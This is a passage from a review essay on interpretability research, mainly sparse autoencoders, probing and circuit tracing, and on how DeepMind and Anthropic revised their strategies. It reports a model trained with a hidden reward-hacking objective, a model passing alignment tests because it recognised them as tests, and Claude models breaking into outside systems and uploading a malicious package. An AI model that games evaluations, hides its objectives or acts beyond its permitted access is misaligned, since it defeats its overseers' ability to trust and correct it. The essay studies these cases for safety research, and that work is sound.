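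Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They deprioritised research on understanding and improving SAEs, but said they might return to it. They kept SAEs as a tool and continued to work on interpretability by other means.

### Probing, steering and unlearning

A single task could have been a bad fit for SAEs, and the DeepMind team said its own result would not have been enough to change course. The team also relied on parallel studies. The broadest was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study of probing for which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The labels in one dataset show whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, and those in another show whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first.

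For each dataset, they picked whichever of five ordinary methods did best on validation data and recorded its test score. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and picked again. The difference between the two test scores is what a practitioner would gain by having SAE probes available. They expected the gain to appear where ordinary probes struggle, so they tried training sets of as few as two examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels on up to half of the examples, and test data from a different domain. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. Newer SAE designs, which reconstruct activations better, were not significantly better for probing either.

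Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAEs in classifiers that detect biology-related misuse. They took each latent's highest activation anywhere in a prompt, which lets a classifier use evidence scattered through the text. Kantamneni and Engels tried this on their own datasets and reported the results in a post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes in that comparison used only the last word or word-piece of the text. Against a probe that learns which parts of the text to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and Engels wrote that promising results for SAEs repeatedly shrank or disappeared once they had tried hard to find a good baseline.

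The same was true of finding errors in datasets. One latent seemed to pick out sentences that a grammar dataset wrongly labelled as correct, but checking which words most strongly activated an ordinary probe gave similar results. The researchers still thought SAEs made the job considerably easier in practice.

A reader of the post objected that even a perfect SAE might fail this test. Kantamneni and Engels had used one layer of the model for every task, and the model might represent the relevant concept in another layer or not at all. An ordinary probe can still work in those cases by combining many weak signals. The reader argued that losing to ordinary probes is therefore weak evidence against using SAEs to trace circuits. According to the reply, the results matter less to people who only want to discover unknown features, but are bad news for anyone who had hoped SAEs would be more widely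 useful.

SAEs also performed poorly at controlling models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering a model to include a given concept in a fluent, relevant answer. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting scored 0.894, LoRA (a lightweight form of fine-tuning) 0.615 and SAEs 0.165. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tested SAEs for removing hazardous biological knowledge from two small models. Suppressing several SAE latents at once had side effects at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning technique.

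Wu and colleagues had conceded that poor labels were partly to blame for the steering result, because an automatic system had named the latents and often missed abstract concepts. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen responded in *Steering LLMs?* by instead matching latents to the tags people put on their Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and keeping the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though prompting was still better.

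This shows that some latents control the concepts in their labels and that the original test underrated SAEs, but not that SAEs equal LoRA. The LoRA score came from the original, often clumsier labels, and prompting also improved when Jørgensen and Hansen switched to simpler ones, so LoRA might have improved too. Their method also needs labelled data, and the main attraction of SAEs was that they didn't need it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to a model and recommend it for research rather than products.

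### How much of a model an SAE captures

All these tests measure how useful SAEs are. Enumerative safety, the plan to list all of a model's features, depends more on how much of the model the latents account for. One way to measure this is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and see how much worse its predictions become.

In 2024, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued that the usual way of reporting this made SAEs look much better than they were. Papers often gave the "loss recovered", which compares the damage done by the SAE with the damage done by wiping out the layer's activations entirely. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, the model with the SAE a loss of 3, and the model with the layer wiped out a loss of 13. Then

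$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{13 - 3}{13 - 2} \approx 91\%$$

That score is worse than it looks. Under the scaling rule used earlier to illustrate Greenblatt's standard, a model with a 50% higher loss is only as good as one trained with about 1/3,000 of the compute.

Real SAEs did better than this invented one, but Bushnaq estimated that inserting a single state-of-the-art SAE usually cut a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of came from OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites the same result, in which GPT-4 with the SAE inserted performed about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Greenblatt had asked for explanations good enough to keep 90%. Tracing circuits through a whole model would also require inserting SAEs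 at many layers, which could reduce performance further. One researcher replied that SAEs might still be useful and that practical tasks were a better test, but the results of practical tests the following year were mostly unfavorable to SAEs.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents are the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations built from known features. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. As in real models, some features were common and many were rare. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of latents and the correct average number active.

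All four SAEs reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% in an easier version of the test where all features were equally common. When some features were rarer than others, every SAE found almost exclusively the common ones. This is a serious problem for a safety case, because the features that inspectors worry about, such as one that is active only when a model detects a chance to deceive, may be among the rarest.

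Korznikov and colleagues also asked whether the standard tests on real models could detect such a failure. They compared SAEs that had random parts with fully trained ones on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version, each latent's direction started random and could move only slightly during training. These SAEs scored 0.87 on how well a language model could describe their latents, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing facts in the model.

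However, "slightly" understates how far the directions could move. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If $\mathbf{r}$ is that starting point and $\mathbf{t}$ is a true feature at right angles to it, both of length 1, then the direction $0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{t}$ meets this requirement and has a similarity of 0.6 with the true feature, so these latents could learn quite a lot. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the scores for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the SAEs accounted for 58% of the variance in the activations instead of 85%. Training clearly affects these measures, but on probing with a single latent, even SAEs with completely frozen directions could match trained ones, probably because a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will contain some that fit any given concept by chance.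 Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of the way researchers evaluate SAEs, and "not a verdict against SAEs" in general.

### Circuit tracing and hidden objectives

The best argument for SAEs and related methods is that they can suggest hypotheses nobody had thought of, while a linear probe tests a hypothesis that researchers already have. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) make this argument for Anthropic's circuit tracing in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They expect that coming up with the right hypothesis will often be the hardest step as models become more capable.

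Circuit tracing uses a relative of the SAE to replace a model's neurons with features, 30 million of them for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It then maps which features influence which others on a single prompt. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the Texas features and activating those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

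They also reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which bears on the charge of cherry-picking. They described their published examples as successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and said that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. This is far more candid than showing only good examples, although the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying.

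A success rate like this limits what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and an inspection would detect a real danger a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean inspection, the chance that the model is dangerous is still about 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that failing to find problems would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

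In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. The model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, it would recommend putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

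This is the most relevant success for SAEs, because the teams were looking for an unknown problem, as a real auditor would be. But it doesn't separate the contribution of SAEs from that of the other methods, and a company auditing its own model would have the training data too. Circuit tracing on a model of this kind later showed that the features for reward-model biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. Lindsey and colleagues had expected them to be active only when a bias was relevant. An auditor who doesn't know what a model's hidden aims are could therefore look for them among the features that are always active when the model is playing the assistant.

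Anthropic was still using SAEs for safety work in mid-2026. *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as valuable for characterising behaviours such as distress or a model's awareness that someone is testing it. Researchers start from a worrying transcript, look at which latents were active, and can then use those latents to monitor other conversations. The June update also describes this process as unwieldy, because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about grammar or particular words.

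The proposed remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the SAE. When a small model wrongly answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the averaged SAE's most active latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles, while the ordinary SAE's were about digits and arithmetic. A language model judge preferred the averaged latents as a description of a turn 77% of the time, though they were worse for telling one turn from another. The comparison included only SAEs, so it doesn't show whether an auditor would learn just as much by asking a language model to read the transcript.

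## 2025 to 2026: Google DeepMind and Anthropic turn from full understanding to practical uses

In April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind published its disappointing results on SAEs, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much more hopeful case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that observing a model's behavior is an unreliable way to detect deception, like trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He said developers need something like an MRI scan that would probably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, as well as vulnerability to jailbreaks. They would scan a model, treat it with further training, and scan it again.

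Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would get this far within five to ten years. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei saw the work as urgent because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, before interpretability was ready.

This aim is more modest than Olah's. Detecting most problems doesn't require a complete list of features. That matters because Anthropic had found about 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, while Amodei thought even a small model might have a billion. But the more modest aim also gives weaker assurance. Suppose again that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If a scan catches nine dangerous models in ten and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.1%. That would be a big improvement on the tools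 of 2025, but Amodei admitted that there was "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". The main evidence that the gap could close was Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise, in which some of the successful teams had used interpretability.

### Two sceptical answers

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model's internal reasoning should be much harder to fake than its outputs. By May 2025 Nanda had come to think that this argument faults behavioural tests for missing a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Superposition and errors in the tools make it very hard to show that a model has no deceptive circuit, even when such a circuit wouldn't be deliberately hidden.

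One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid this problem by running only that part and leaving out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another replied that existing explanations covered perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they described. Nanda added that an SAE's reconstruction can contain information nobody has understood, for instance in the exact strengths of its latents, so "the part we understand" might still contain the deception.

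Nanda concluded that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several. He suggested that high reliability might roughly mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Three safeguards that each catch 90% of cases would reach that standard if they failed independently, because the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If they all miss the same cases, three are no better than one. So even a mediocre internal monitor is worth having if it fails in different cases from a monitor that reads the model's output. For early powerful systems, though, Nanda expected reading the model's written reasoning to be an easier way to improve safety than interpretability.

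Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, went further and argued that the whole approach starts at the wrong level. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules, and neural networks are also complex systems, whose power comes from countless weak interactions between their parts. Their weights take up terabytes, while an explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp. If a paragraph could capture what a model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation also leaves out rare cases, which is where the risks often are.

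They backed this with a list of methods that had caused excitement and then disappointed. A 2020 paper found that saliency maps, which are meant to show the parts of an input that matter most, barely changed when some of the network's layers were set to random values. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT with a compelling pattern, but the pattern vanished on another dataset. DeepMind itself spent months studying a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and its explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

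Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred a top-down approach, representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. Mechanistic interpretability's track record supports their position better than their argument about the length of explanations does. Greenblatt had already allowed for an explanation too long for anyone to read, which people would query with software. A single pattern for honesty is also a much shorter description of a model than a set of circuits, so it should miss even more of the rare cases.

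The article also opens with a mistake. It states that DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, when the team had said this only about research on SAEs. (A later passage in the article gets it right.)

### The pragmatic vision

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would now work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, using whatever methods suited those problems. They acknowledged that this is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense, but thought the label unimportant.

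Their motivating example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction in the activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested while the model ran, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda opened a talk on the change of strategy, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), with the same example.

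The case is a good example because the internal evidence changed the answer to a question that a company has to settle before release. The true rate might be higher, since the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. The researchers needed only one direction, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott had recommended, and didn't need a circuit or any account of how the model recognises a test. A method that doesn't use the model's internals might also have worked. Nanda had suggested in May that testers could edit a model's written reasoning so that it seems to have concluded it is not in a test.

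The DeepMind team's main rule is to choose a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for the real goal. A proxy is good if succeeding at it would convince researchers that they had made progress on the goal. For a team that wants trustworthy safety tests, a reasonable proxy is getting a present-day model to stop detecting when it is being tested. After choosing a proxy, the DeepMind team tries the simplest method that might work, and uses something like an SAE only if there is a reason to.

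Nanda, Engels and colleagues drew this lesson from their own work. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with few latents. The scores improved, but nobody knew how a given amount of error affected an SAE's usefulness. The team felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. It learned far more from testing SAEs against linear probes on harmful prompts. This comparison resembles the engineer's test that Casper proposed in 2023.

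Hendrycks thanked Nanda for changing course publicly, since "most people pivot quietly", and called the outcome entirely foreseeable. Richard Ngo was unhappy with the change. He repeated his 2023 argument that nobody can list the uses of a great discovery in advance, and added that Newton and Darwin would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. One reply was that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Another was that open-ended curiosity had also helped to produce the AI systems people were now worried about.

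The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because the DeepMind team still wanted exploratory projects driven by curiosity, as long as researchers eventually checked them against a task. Newton's theory also had to pass such a check, by predicting the orbits of planets. Ngo's argument does show that an early failure on a proxy task is weak grounds for abandoning an idea, especially if only a mature version of the idea could do the task.

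*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects to measuring progress on proxy tasks and tells researchers to commit either "to understanding the machine" or to "moving the metric". A method can score well without showing researchers how the model works. For example, a probe that relied on the question marks in DeepMind's data on harmful prompts would have scored well on test data with the same flaw, and a researcher who looked only at the score would have had no reason to investigate. Testing on unfamiliar data reduces this problem, but only for the differences that researchers think to test.

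### The case for staying ambitious

That same month, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares practical methods to debugging a program with print statements, which each give a little information but can add up to a misleading picture. Full understanding is like using a proper debugger, which often shows at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expected future AI to look very different from current models, so a fix that nobody understands may stop working without warning.

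The essay rests partly on results from new models that Gao's team trained with sparse connections, so that each part interacts with few others. In these models, about half a dozen channels and neurons could explain behaviour roughly as complex as that explained by the 2022 circuit for names in GPT-2 small, and a person could often understand the circuit fully in a day. The GPT-2 circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads (the components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. That makes over 1,500 channels, and the circuit doesn't cover the layers of ordinary neurons.

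The test of these circuits was also somewhat stricter. As in the earlier study, the researchers replaced everything outside a circuit with its average activation, but they averaged over all kinds of training text instead of only sentences like those in the task.

Gao also acknowledged that every existing method still scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures of understanding the field can think of. The test Gao's team used is less strict than causal scrubbing. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also much less readable than those in the chosen circuits, so the work doesn't yet pass Greenblatt's test of explaining parts chosen at random. The sparse models are new ones built to be readable, but Gao guessed that the methods could extend to existing models, and hoped to get as far as an interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

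A commenter pressed Gao on what "full understanding" could mean, since a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Perhaps it is enough to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires knowing all the detail. That leaves a good but fallible explanation, and even this is hard to get in practice, because some components work against the model's answer and others compensate when a researcher removes one. The commenter also asked how ambitious researchers would differ from pragmatic ones if they settled for fallible explanations.

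One answer is that they may differ in how long their methods keep working. Another commenter argued that any internal signal loses value once developers start selecting models by it, because selection favours models whose bad behaviour the signal misses. An explanation of why the model misbehaves might let developers correct the cause instead. The commenter thought ambitious work could plausibly arrive in time, but used "promising" to mean that it might produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

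In 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the founders of the circuits program, offered a more radical reason for hope. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field misread its founding evidence for superposition. He and Olah had found that InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out, so the network wasn't storing a car there. He blames most of the unreadable neurons in InceptionV1's later layers on design problems. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

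Cammarata's preliminary figures for a language model, Qwen3-32B, are nearly as high. Counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, he estimates that roughly 90% have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. If he is right, researchers spent years trying to separate functions that were mostly separate already, and the failures of SAEs are weak evidence about whether people can understand networks.

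The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reported that the head of OpenAI took a particular interest in this work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer. Some researchers were more doubtful. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

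Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Someone can know that a neuron responds to the Titanic and still understand little about how the model uses it, together with thousands of others, to produce an output. Cammarata notes that his percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

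### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic, where Olah had continued the circuits program, announced its own change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had historically focused on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study models' thinking "at different levels of abstraction", so it was no longer committed to building every explanation from the smallest parts. Basic science remained a priority, but now focused on how models think and how training generalises.

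Lindsey's reasons are mostly about how AI has changed. One is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

These findings weaken the case for monitoring models' written reasoning, the approach that Segerie preferred in 2023 and that Nanda had ranked ahead of interpretability in 2025. Neither finding shows a model hiding a plan, and a monitor can still catch what a model writes down. But Segerie's case assumed that models couldn't work out a dangerous plan silently, which becomes less safe to assume as they get better at solving problems that way. The decline at two leading companies also suggests that written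 reasoning won't stay readable by default.

Another reason is that models had begun to cause real incidents that needed explaining. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

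A record of the model's actions is enough to establish that this happened, but it is less helpful for deciding how worried to be. A model that suspected the repository was real and carried on has a much more serious fault than one that sincerely but mistakenly believed it was simulated. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had already named motivated reasoning as one of the problems behind the incidents, which is a judgement about how a model came to its beliefs.

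Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that his team has put significant effort into them. An investigator can read any doubts the model writes down, but if it writes none, or writes an excuse instead, activations may be the only other evidence. Interpretability therefore has a clear use in these investigations, although the Sonnet 4.5 case demonstrates its value better because there one can compare the result with and without the internal method.

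Finding the incidents, by contrast, meant reading transcripts. After an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one case, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2% of the total. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests, likewise noticed from the model's behaviour that something had gone wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Segerie's prediction that companies would catch misbehaving models mostly by ordinary means was correct for these incidents.

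Many of the newer tools for studying a model's internals don't use circuits either. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text, with a method called natural language autoencoders. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a text to get one fixed conversion for each layer. Some positions give very noisy results, so an improved version that Anthropic described in October 2026 sorts the activations into groups and mostly discards the groups that produce poor readings.

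These tools suit an investigator who wants to know what a model was thinking at a particular moment without having to work out how it got there. But a fluent translation can be wrong. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that a system that puts a model's thoughts into words can "hallucinate the cognition you're trying to monitor". Researchers can test a translation by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the translation implies. That test may show nothing for thoughts that would affect behaviour only in rare situations, so researchers would then need to know something about the mechanism.
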